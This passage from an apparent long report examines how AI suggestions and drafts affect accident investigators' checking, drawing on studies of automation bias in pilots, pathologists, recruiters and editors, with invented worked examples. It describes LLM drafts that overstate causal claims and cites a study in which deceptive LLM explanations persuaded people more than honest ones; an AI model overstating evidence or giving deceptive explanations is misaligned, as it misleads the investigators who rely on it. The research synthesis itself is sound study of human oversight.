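If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI system gives 40%, and the pathologist then settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. Rosbach's team used a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1. The average was 0.51, which means the pathologists gave the AI's estimate about as much influence as their own.

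Moving partway towards a wrong answer matters most near a threshold. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one common kind of DNA test, so the move from 20% to 30% would change the decision about whether to run it. Rosbach and colleagues found that specialists crossed this threshold to agree with the AI system in 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI. In 38 of these, about 7% of the 560, the specialist abandoned a correct assessment made without AI, and in the other 29 the specialist corrected a wrong one.

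The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI system was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among assessments where it was wrong must be higher. But part of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give answers on different sides of a cutoff by chance, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. The figure is consistent with earlier medical research, which Rosbach and colleagues summarise as showing rates of 6% to 11%.

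The AI system also reduced the specialists' average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would probably adopt the system, but among the specialists who crossed the line to agree with the AI, more ended up wrong than right.

The countdown made these reversals worse but not more common. Specialists who went from right to wrong ended up an average of 28 points from the correct value under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. Specialists also relied on the AI system more under time pressure, though more experienced specialists relied on it less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so investigators' confidence in an answer reached with AI is a poor guide to whether they checked it.

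The image contained all the evidence in this experiment. The specialists did not have to decide whom to interview or which component to keep, so the study measures how a suggested answer affects judgement but not how it affects the search. The specialists also answered in percentages, so one who was undecided between 20% and 40% could answer 30%. Investigators cannot average causes in this way, and those in the ferry case had no sensible midpoint between a distracted master and a failed lever.

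### Fewer answers of "I don't know"

Safety investigators can also report that they could not determine the cause. An AI suggestion may make them less likely to do so, judging by five online experiments with 3,132 people. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an LLM that the researchers had chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong.

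In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, the AI answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. This setup is the closest to software that puts a summary at the top of every case file.

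Some fall in "don't know" answers is to be expected, because people who have looked something up no longer think they don't know it. More worryingly, they also gave fewer correct answers. Without payment for accuracy, people were right on 27.5% of the questions when they worked alone and on 9.2% when they had AI. Since the AI group answered more questions, some people must have dropped an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for the AI's. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

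Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some people gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When the researchers repeated this rule before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2% and were right 16% of the time instead of 11%. But people who worked alone under the same rule declined 41% of the time.

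The participants answered film trivia questions with no evidence to examine, little reason to care and nobody reviewing their answers. A safety investigator has far more than ten cents at stake and must defend the finding to colleagues, and nobody knows how much of the effect would remain under those conditions. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as declining, so part of the fall in declining may come from bored people who copied the AI answer instead of leaving a blank.

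Even a small effect would matter in cases that investigators should leave open. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* showed in tests that LLMs name a cause even for some cases that official investigators left undetermined. Investigators who received such an answer in an open case would have to reject a clear explanation and admit that they had none, while the families and the press waited. If the ferry's control unit had already lost its data when the investigators thought to ask for it, the honest finding would have been that the master slowed late for reasons they could not establish, but the phone call would have made that finding very hard to write.

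### Following a good adviser

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) argues that it is sensible to follow advice that is usually right, and that experiments using deliberately bad advice can make sensible people look foolish. Collins raises this objection to a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI system was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the first of two experiments, they then reversed some of the system's predictions, which cut its accuracy in the main task to 58%. The workers often followed the system when it was wrong, and the researchers called this anchoring bias.

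Collins replies that the workers used the information they had. People who ignored the system would have avoided its errors but also missed its correct answers. In the second experiment, people who worked alone did better when the AI system was wrong, and those who had its help did much better when it was right. Overall, the two groups performed about equally well because the system was roughly as good as an unaided person.

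Collins adds that people more often trust good advice too little. He cites a review of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone, although they did well more often on creative tasks. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) also found that people gave their own judgement too much weight, even when they knew how good their adviser was, and that they lost most with the best advisers.

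Much of this objection is right. The pathologists gave the AI system's estimates an average weight of 0.51, close to the even split that researchers recommend for independent advice of similar quality. Moving towards the system's estimate was not a mistake in itself, and the specialists did give less weight to its poorer estimates, though they never disregarded them. An investigator doesn't show automation bias by taking an LLM's hypothesis seriously enough to test it.

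The objection is weaker for findings. An investigator can rationally follow an adviser only if they know roughly how often it is right about similar cases. Pathologists can measure this by comparing a system's estimates with careful cell counts. Accident investigators can only test a system on closed cases, and the accidents that get a full investigation are often unusual.

A finding also has to meet a standard of proof that a likely guess does not. If an LLM names the right cause in 84% of cases, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, an agency that adopted all its answers might well be right more often than a tired, rushed team. But the agency would be publishing guesses as established facts, and readers could not tell which 16% were wrong. The ATSB's test of "existence and influence" depends on evidence from the accident under investigation, so the LLM's record on other accidents cannot help satisfy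 it.

If many agencies follow the same system, they will also miss the same kinds of cause, and later investigators who search the published reports will find many cases that seem to confirm that pattern. Investigations are worth funding partly because they can discover hazards nobody expected, and such discoveries are the first thing lost under a policy of following the most likely answer.

### Whether AI could widen the search

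Some consultants claim that AI instead makes investigators less biased. In The Safety Mag's *Generative AI in Incident Investigation*, they describe a factory investigation that would normally have ended with the finding that an operator was badly trained. The AI instead raised several questions at once, such as why the procedure was ambiguous and why other operators had made similar errors. The investigators then found frequent changes to procedures and rushed shift handovers. The consultants also recommend asking the AI to argue against the team's conclusions.

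The idea is plausible. MacLean's investigators blamed the worker more than the evidence justified, and a list of other possible causes might have reminded them to look further. In Zhong's tests, some recent LLMs proposed hypotheses about as good as those in official reports. Proposing causes may also be closer to the creative tasks on which people working with AI have done relatively well. In the ferry case, an investigator who asked an LLM for ten ways a ferry could fail to slow down would very likely have seen engine control on the list.

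But the article relies on anecdotes from people who advise on such projects. It has no comparison group and no count of the causes that teams found with and without AI. Its claim that AI brings no assumptions to an investigation is wrong, because GPT-4o's tendency to cite inattention is in effect an assumption.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues on theoretical grounds that an AI-generated analysis narrows the search for hazards. The paper is about safety engineers, who look for hazards before an accident, but the reasoning also applies readily to accident investigators. Engineers who start from an AI-generated analysis tend to think in its categories, and they check what it contains instead of looking for what it omits. They also doubt any hazard that they found and the AI system did not. Managers who have watched the software finish in minutes allow less time for the work.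 Siddique estimates that 60% to 70% of the engineers' effort goes into checking, but this figure is a guess.

Siddique also argues that these effects multiply. If each of three effects reduced the hazards engineers find to 80% of what they would otherwise have found, together they would reduce them to about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This assumes that the effects are independent. In practice they probably overlap, since an engineer who thinks in the software's categories also spends the day checking them, and multiplying would then exaggerate the loss. Siddique ran no experiment that could settle this.

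An LLM's list of possible causes widens a team's search only if it adds more factors than it causes the team to miss. Suppose an accident has ten contributing factors and a team working alone would find six. An LLM lists five, four of which the team would have found anyway, so it adds one. If the team still finds all six of its own, the total is seven. If reading the list causes the team to miss one of the two factors that only it would have found, the total is six, the same as without the LLM. If the team misses both, the total is five, one fewer than without the LLM. The investigators would notice the factor that the list added but not the ones they never looked for, so they could honestly report that the LLM had widened their search when it had narrowed it.

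Real lists also contain many bad suggestions. Siddique cites a test in which only 19% to 37% of the hazard scenarios that four LLMs generated for industrial processes were valid, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions ChatGPT proposed. Ruling these out leaves a team less time for its own ideas. The effect of a list therefore depends heavily on how the team uses it, including whether its members wrote down their own hypotheses before seeing it.

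### Testing investigators directly

No known experiment or survey has measured how accident investigators respond to a cause that an AI system suggests. Their response is the least tested step, and it did the most harm in the ferry case, where the suggestion determined which evidence the team requested before the rest disappeared.

Simulated investigations could test whether a suggested cause narrows the search for others. Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) described the method in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*. They considered earlier research on investigators' bias too unlike real work, in which investigators must choose what information to acquire as well as interpret it, so they developed simulations that include that choice. An agency could give the same simulated accident to two groups of investigators, show only one group a wrong but plausible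 cause from an LLM, and record every request for evidence. A third group could receive a list of ten possible causes, to test the claim that AI widens the search.

Recruitment would be the main difficulty. MacLean recruited 39 professionals for four conditions, and the smallest group had six. Several agencies would probably have to pool their investigators to get a clear answer, perhaps by building the exercise into training they already run.

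## How checking weakens when the system is usually right

A wrong suggestion can mislead an investigator on the first day with a new AI system. Automation complacency takes longer to develop, and more accurate tools probably make it worse because their users have fewer reminders that the tools can be wrong.

### Why a good record reduces checking

Checking takes time that a busy investigator could spend on something else. If she plays back an hour of interview audio against the AI transcript and finds no mistakes, she has spent that hour confirming what she expected instead of dealing with a metallurgy report and two overdue cases. Next time she will probably play back twenty minutes. Checking less is a sensible response to experience up to a point, but she has no easy way of knowing where that point is.

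A run of transcripts with no mistakes found is weaker evidence of a tool's reliability than it feels. Suppose a transcription tool makes a serious mistake in one transcript out of twenty. About 36% of investigators (0.95^20) would see no serious mistake in their first twenty transcripts. The run an investigator remembers also includes any transcripts whose mistakes he missed. If he starts to check less carefully, he finds fewer mistakes, and the tool seems to have improved.

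Success on one task also does not guarantee success on the next. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged" because they do well on some expert questions but still fail at simpler jobs such as counting objects in an image. An investigator who has watched a system summarise a difficult engineering report correctly will naturally trust it to count the bolts in a photograph, even though it may get the count wrong.

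People may check less carefully when finding an error gives them more work. In 2025, Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged made less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants' attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their performance, with sceptics catching more errors than people who favoured automation. An investigator who doubts a sentence in an AI draft has more work to do than a data labeller, because she has to open the source, settle the point, rewrite the passage and perhaps reconsider a later paragraph that relied on it. But she also has far more reason to get it right, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

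### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Psychologists first measured complacency in flight simulations. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant detection rate were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions the routine missed than those with the changing rate.

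Some of the constant routines were consistently inaccurate, so a steady record apparently made people less vigilant even when it was a poor one. This complicates the usual advice to match checking to a tool's accuracy, because people seem to notice changes in accuracy more readily than its level.

The effect vanished when monitoring was the only task, and people detected the failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. An investigator who skims an AI summary between two site visits is like the participants who also had to steer. A colleague with a free day to compare the summary with the evidence is better placed, though comparing pages for a week is much duller than watching a screen for half an hour.

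In the best-known experiment with professionals, published in 1998 as *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with "glass cockpits", where computer screens have largely replaced separate dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During preparation, the researchers reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. In flight, the computer displayed a false fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

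The pilots did not follow the right procedure, even though their questionnaire answers showed that they knew it. Those answers rule out defending them on the grounds that ignoring a real fire may be worse than losing one good engine.

Pilots also tended to remember the signs they would have expected to see, including ones that had not appeared. This is a problem for any agency that relies on reviewers' assurances. An investigator who accepted an AI system's account of a fire might later recall seeing soot in the photographs when only the draft mentioned it. She might then sign a statement that she had checked the evidence, believing it to be true when it was not.

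The researchers also tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable cross-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. In a separate experiment mentioned in Aviation Today, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. Perhaps working through the paper list made the pilots look at the instruments.

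None of these pilots flew the same flight without the computer's help, so the experiment could not show how many errors the computer had caused. The psychologist Linda Skitka, with Mosier and Burdick, compared people working with and without such help in an experiment published in 1999, which she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid was right about 88 events, failed to announce six, and was wrong about six.

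Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. A small minority followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Subtracting the published averages shows that they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. An agency that compared only the totals would see a gain of five and miss that its staff were now making mistakes they had almost never made before.

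The students underestimated the aid, so overrating it does not explain their errors. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated about 81%, and they similarly underestimated how often its instructions were right. Students who believed that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Skitka explained to Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and people in groups also tend to work less hard when others share the job. An investigator may therefore have little trust in the AI system and still leave the reading to it.

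Reminders did not help much either. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions, told another that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the teaching significantly reduced this number, and it did not reduce omission errors. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member.

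Checking is harder for an accident investigator than in these tasks in one way and easier in another. The students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate, while an investigator may have to read forty pages of incomplete maintenance records to check one sentence in an AI draft. But the investigator has weeks and can go back, whereas the students had seconds to respond.

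### When the better system gets the lazier user

Economists describe the same problem as one of incentives. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can accept an AI recommendation about a job candidate or examine the application herself. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one is worth 0. Examining the application takes effort, which reduces her payoff by C, but in this simplified model it always reveals the right answer, so examining is worth 1 − C. Accepting the recommendation is worth the probability that it is right, so she examines the application only when that probability is below 1 − C.

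If the effort of examining an application is set at 0.1, the recruiter examines it only when the AI's recommendation has less than a 90% chance of being right. When every recommendation has an 85% chance of being right, she examines every application and makes no mistakes. If a better system raises the chance to 95%, she examines none and is wrong 5% of the time. The better system has made the combined result worse, and only a nearly perfect one would make up the loss. Real checking misses some errors, but Dell'Acqua argues that the basic conflict between accuracy and effort would remain if checking only improved the odds of a correct decision.

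The recruiter in this model reasons soundly, because the effort she saves matters more to her than the occasional mistake. The organisation may weigh the two differently. For an accident report the difference could be large, because the reviewer does all the work of opening the maintenance file, while most of the harm from a misdirected recommendation falls on passengers.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job. They judged the candidates' mathematical ability, which the international survey that supplied the résumés had measured, so he could score every decision. Some recruiters had no AI help. Others had a perfect system, a good one or a poorer one, and those with AI knew which kind they had. Recruiters with the poorer system spent more time on the résumés, followed the recommendations less automatically and judged more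 accurately than those with the good one. They also improved as they went along.

The difference in accuracy was small, though. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the poorer system and 74.4% with the good one. On their own, the poorer system was right 75% of the time and the good one 85%. So recruiters using the poorer system were barely more accurate than the system alone, and those using the good system were about 11 points less accurate than it was alone.

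The recruiters with the good system don't seem to have simply accepted its recommendations. They were wrong in 25.6% of their decisions, although the system was wrong in only 15% of its recommendations. They must therefore have overturned at least about one in eight of its correct recommendations (10.6 ÷ 85), and more if they caught any of its errors. They may still have been careless, reading less of each résumé and then overriding the system without good reason. But on these figures, an organisation that wanted accurate callbacks would have done best to let the system decide.

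Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because it only just reached statistical significance on the confidence-based measure named in Dell'Acqua's preregistered plan. The descriptions of the two systems also differed in several ways, including "very well" versus "well" and "a few mistakes" versus "some", so it is unclear which words made the recruiters relax. Collins has more faith in the results on time and effort. These are probably more useful to an accident investigation agency, since they suggest that the way a tool is described can change how hard people work when they use it.

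People can stop thinking for themselves even when a system hasn't given them a long run of correct answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", and in 2026 they reported three experiments on it with 1,372 people. Participants answered reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at any error rate, the chatbot would raise the average score if it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40). An organisation could then introduce a chatbot that was usually wrong and still see its average improve. Paying participants and giving them feedback improved their answers but did not remove the pattern. The puzzles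 take a minute or so and need no outside evidence, so they test reasoning more than checking.

### Counting the errors that survive

Less checking does not always mean more errors in the published report, because the draft may have contained fewer to begin with. The number left after review is

surviving errors = errors in the draft × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an agency's AI drafts contain 500 proposed findings a year, of which 4% are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones. Of the 20 errors, 10 survive. The agency then buys a better tool that gets only 1% wrong, and the reviewers relax so much that they catch just 15% of the errors. An average of 4.25 of the five errors now survive each year, so the reports are more accurate even though the reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors.

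All of these inputs are invented, as are the others in this table. Nobody has measured either rate for AI drafts of accident reports.

| Wrong in the draft | Errors among 500 findings | Share caught | Errors corrected | Errors surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 3% | 15 | 15% | 2.25 | 12.75 |
| 1% | 5 | 15% | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 4% | 20 | 15% | 3 | 17 |
| 1% | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |

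A small improvement in accuracy is more dangerous than a large one. If the new tool gets 3% wrong instead of 4%, and the share of errors caught falls to 15% as before, 12.75 errors remain, compared with 10 under the old tool. Reviewers would need to catch at least a third of the errors to keep the total from rising above 10. With a 1% error rate there are only five errors, so the agency would be better off than with the old tool even if reviewers caught none of them.

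The last two rows of the table show why managers may not notice the difference. In both, reviewers correct three errors in the year, but they miss two in one case and 17 in the other. Similarly, a fall in corrections could equally mean a better tool or a more careless reviewer. To find out which, the agency needs to count the errors separately, for example by having someone compare a random sample of findings with the original evidence line by line.

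The same formula gives the catch rate at which reviewed AI drafts are as accurate as unaided work. If investigators writing without AI get a share *u* of their findings wrong, and the AI draft gets a share *e* wrong, the two are equal when *e* × (1 − share caught) = *u*. Rearranging gives

share that reviewers must catch = 1 − *u* ÷ *e*

If unaided investigators had an error rate of 2% (an invented figure), reviewers of an AI draft with a 4% error rate would have to catch half of its errors to match them. They would have to catch three-quarters if the draft's error rate were 8%, but only a fifth if it were 2.5%. A draft with a 1% error rate would be more accurate than the unaided investigators' work even without review. Later reviewers will see both kinds of report, and the comparison still holds after their review only if they catch the same share of errors in each.

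Reviewers can also add errors by changing correct answers, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters evidently did. A fuller count includes these as well as the errors they miss, so the agency needs a higher catch rate. If a draft has 500 findings and 1% are wrong, a reviewer who wrongly changed 1% of the 495 correct findings would add about five errors, as many as the draft started with.

Skitka's results allow the same calculation with real numbers. The aid failed on 12 events out of 100, and the students responded correctly to about 5.6 of them, a catch rate of 47%. They also got about five of the other 88 wrong. That makes about 11 mistakes, close to the 12 they would have made if they had always followed the aid, and fewer than the 16 made by students who worked alone. By the break-even rule, the aid was worth having even without checking.

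That conclusion assumes every mistake is equally bad, which would be hard to justify in an accident report. The students without the aid spread their mistakes over the ordinary events, while those with it made more than half of theirs where the aid had failed. If an LLM handles familiar accidents well and fails on unusual ones, the remaining errors will tend to concern hazards nobody has recognised before. In the first example, the better tool left 4.25 errors instead of 10. If each of those did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as an average error under the old tool, total harm would rise even though there were fewer errors.

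Faster drafting can also offset the improvement. If an agency used the 1% tool to produce 1,200 findings a year instead of 500, with the same weak review, it would publish about 10 wrong ones, as many as it did with the old tool. Many would still consider this worthwhile, because readers would get more than twice as many findings with about the same number of errors.

The unaided error rate is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. Agencies know which findings they have had to correct, but a wrong finding that nobody challenged is still recorded as correct. Without that rate, an agency cannot calculate how much checking an AI draft needs to match its own past work, so it can only check as much as its resources allow and keep measuring how many errors get through.

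### Whether experts are less susceptible

Many experiments on automation bias use students or online workers on unfamiliar, one-off tasks. Professionals doing their own work have knowledge to compare with the machine's output, so they might well be less prone to the bias. Among the pathologists Rosbach and colleagues tested, those with more experience relied less on AI estimates. But the pathologists had all the evidence in front of them, whereas an investigator reading a summary of interviews has to fetch the interviews before she can use what she knows.

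Other results suggest the opposite. Nearly all the airline pilots obeyed the false fire message. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the difference between the good and the poorer system came mainly from experienced recruiters. They did well with the poorer system because they could improve on its advice, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with the better ones. With a perfect system, experienced recruiters lost accuracy by thinking for themselves, since any departure from a perfect recommendation is a mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence that expertise makes people lazy, and somewhat better evidence that experts have trouble recognising when a system is more accurate than they are.

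Reviews of the research have not settled whether AI support leads to automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies of people who analysed data or made decisions with AI support. Some found automation bias and others found little or none. Findings about experts conflicted even when the systems had the same role of suggesting one answer for the person to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute these differences to poor descriptions of the tasks, studies without a realistic context, and too little testing on the systems' intended users. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and considered research on modern AI at work limited.

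Part of the disagreement may come from treating expertise as one thing. Ziadeh and Knoche separate knowledge of the field from knowledge of data analysis and knowledge of AI. They found that people who know the field well depend less on a system's explanation of a particular recommendation, because they can often decide from the raw data. This would protect an accident investigator only on the subjects she knows well. A former airline engineer would probably spot a wrong statement about a fuel pump, but an AI draft of the same report may also cover cabin evacuation, crew rosters and the weather, about which she knows no more than any other careful reader. She may carry her confidence from the engine pages over to those sections.

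In the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, overloaded users sometimes followed the AI system to save effort and sometimes stopped using it because it added to their work. Researchers do not know why users react differently. In the same understaffed office, one investigator could approve drafts and another could delete them, both without reading them.

### What "complacency" explains

Critics of the word "complacency" object that it describes an outcome but is treated as a cause. An observer calls a person complacent for missing a machine's error, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed error. An accident report that blames a crash on a complacent crew has the same fault. It doesn't explain why competent people looked elsewhere, and the obvious recommendation, to be more vigilant, doesn't change anything about their work.

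The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues supports much of this criticism. People who only had to monitor the system caught its failures very well. If complacency were simply an attitude that a steady machine induces, they should have shown it too. People missed more failures when they had other tasks to do, so an agency that wants better checking should first look at what else it asks reviewers to do.

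Calling an investigator complacent can be useful if there is a standard for how much checking is enough. That standard depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm it can prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of an AI system's statements are wrong, and that checking a statement takes one hour and catches 80% of errors. Each check then prevents 0.008 errors on average, so it is worthwhile only if an error does at least as much harm as losing 125 hours of work. Skipping the check may therefore be reasonable for a note of an internal meeting but negligent for a statement that a safety recommendation depends on. A single missed error is not enough to show that an investigator was complacent. One would need to know how much they checked, which errors were likely and what other work they had that day.

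Investigators can fail to check an AI draft properly in several ways. One never opens the maintenance file. Another opens it, sees an entry that contradicts the draft, and decides the entry is a clerical error. A third reads the same entry but doesn't take it in, because she has just read a summary of what the page contains. All three sign the same wrong finding. More time might help the first investigator, but it is less likely to help the other two, who had already looked at the evidence.

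## How a finished draft persuades its reader

A suggested cause can be as short as "handbrake not applied". An investigator given only those words still has to find the evidence, decide which of it matters and write the argument. When she receives a finished AI draft, the LLM has already selected the facts, arranged them so that one seems to lead to the next, and set how certain the account sounds, which leaves her to edit the argument.

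### The same evidence as a list and as a paragraph

In an invented rail accident, an empty wagon rolls out of a siding at night and hits a maintenance vehicle. The investigators have the following evidence:

- A track sensor recorded the wagon leaving the siding at 02:14. The siding slopes down towards the main line.
- A fitter found the handbrake off after the collision, which had bent the brake's shaft.
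- The shunter who parked the wagon said that he always applies the handbrake, but he did not specifically remember doing so that night.
- He was ten hours into a twelve-hour shift, his fourth night shift in a row.
- The wagon passed its annual inspection eleven months earlier. The inspection does not measure how hard the handbrake grips.
- Two track workers walked through the siding after midnight.

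An LLM turns this list into a paragraph for the report. The words in italics go beyond the evidence.

> The wagon ran away at 02:14 *because the shunter had not applied the handbrake*. He was ten hours into his fourth consecutive night shift, and *fatigue caused him to forget this step*. At interview he *could not account for his actions*. The wagon had passed its annual inspection, *which ruled out a mechanical fault*.

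| Words in the draft | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "because the shunter had not applied the handbrake" | The handbrake was off after the collision. Somebody may have released it, or the impact may have. |
| "fatigue caused him to forget this step" | His hours make fatigue plausible. Nothing shows that he was tired, or that he forgot. |
| "could not account for his actions" | He did not remember one routine action, and said that he always does it. |
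| "which ruled out a mechanical fault" | The inspection was eleven months old and did not measure the handbrake's grip. |
| No mention of the track workers | Two other people had access to the brake. |

Every number in the paragraph is right. A reviewer who checked the time, the shift and the inspection against the file would find no errors, because the unsupported inferences are mostly in the words that join the facts, such as "because", "caused" and "ruled out". The paragraph also omits the track workers, so a reader has no reason to ask who else was near the brake. Suppose the handbrake was on but too weak to hold the wagon, and the collision released it. A railway that relied on the paragraph would retrain its shunters and keep the weak brakes on its other wagons.

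The accident is invented, but *Not Until the Evidence Says So* found that LLMs often overstate their evidence in this way. An investigator writing the paragraph herself would have had to choose the word "because", and might have asked whether she could defend it. She may be less likely to ask when she is editing a well-written sentence that already contains the word.

### Recommendations with reasons

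Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, separated the effect of an AI recommendation from the effect of the text around it. In the first round of a global health contest run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social ventures, 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 real entries should go forward. They worked either without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with that recommendation and written reasons for it. Lane and colleagues point out that an LLM generates both the recommendation and the reasons as plausible text. The reasons were therefore not a record of how GPT-4 had reached its recommendation.

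The reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts and non-experts reacted alike. The rail paragraph contains both kinds of statement. An investigator can look up the length of the shunter's shift, but must judge whether fatigue made the shunter forget the brake. These results suggest that written reasons would influence the investigator most on the question of fatigue.

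Following more recommendations did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions from the experiment and found that adding reasons to the recommendations did not improve decision quality. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the newest version of the paper adds that the reasons led people to follow wrong rejections. People given the reasons turned down more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance, and overrode GPT-4 less often when it was wrong.

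In the 2025 conference paper, both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but the newest version reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. The evidence that reasons increased compliance without improving decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence on how recommendations with reasons compare with no AI. The study also judged decisions against a panel's opinion, because there is no objective answer to whether a venture deserves a prize.

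Wrongly rejecting a good entry is similar to wrongly dismissing a hypothesis. If the investigators accept the draft's claim that an inspection "ruled out a mechanical fault", they may stop considering the brake and never send it for testing.

Written reasons can also give a careful reader something to challenge. Lane's team tracked mouse movements and found that screeners who engaged more with GPT-4's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode its recommendation more often. But these screeners may have engaged more because they already doubted the recommendation, so the finding doesn't show that closer reading causes people to override it.

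*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking while people decided whether to accept an AI system's advice about a shift plan. When the screen showed explanations, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They did not accept significantly more advice, though, so looking less at the plan had no visible effect on their decisions. Participants liked the explanations, and several said they trusted the system more because of them, so an agency could not judge such a feature by asking its staff whether it helped.

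An explanation's persuasiveness is also not a reliable test of its accuracy. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found, in a study of 589 people, that deceptive explanations from an LLM were more persuasive than honest ones. The result does not predict how persuasive an ordinary wrong draft would be, because no agency would ask an LLM to deceive its investigators.

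### Editing instead of writing

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues measured how much experts change a text they did not write (*Accepted with Minor Revisions*, 2026). Researchers edited abstracts of scientific papers, and other experts then decided whether to accept them for an imaginary conference. Some abstracts came from an LLM and others from people, and only some editors knew which kind they had. The editors' pay depended partly on the result, so they had a reason to edit well.

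Editors who did not know the source of the abstracts changed the AI ones less than the human ones, often because they found the AI text more readable. When editors knew the source, they edited both kinds about equally, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human writing. The label had only a minor effect on how they treated the AI text, so an agency that labels its AI drafts should not expect the label alone to make investigators rewrite them more. Editors with PhDs did change AI text more extensively, which is somewhat reassuring for an agency with experienced staff.

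Hazra and colleagues measured how much people rewrote, much of it stylistic, not how many false statements they caught. The reviewers accepted abstracts from both sources equally often, so editing a good draft lightly may simply be efficient. An investigator can leave a sound AI paragraph almost untouched without being careless.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which the text did contain a known error. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with five answers and a mark of 5 out of 10. The page listed which answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for teachers who saw work with four right answers, and 2 for those who saw work with only one. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had.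 Each teacher then gave their own mark.

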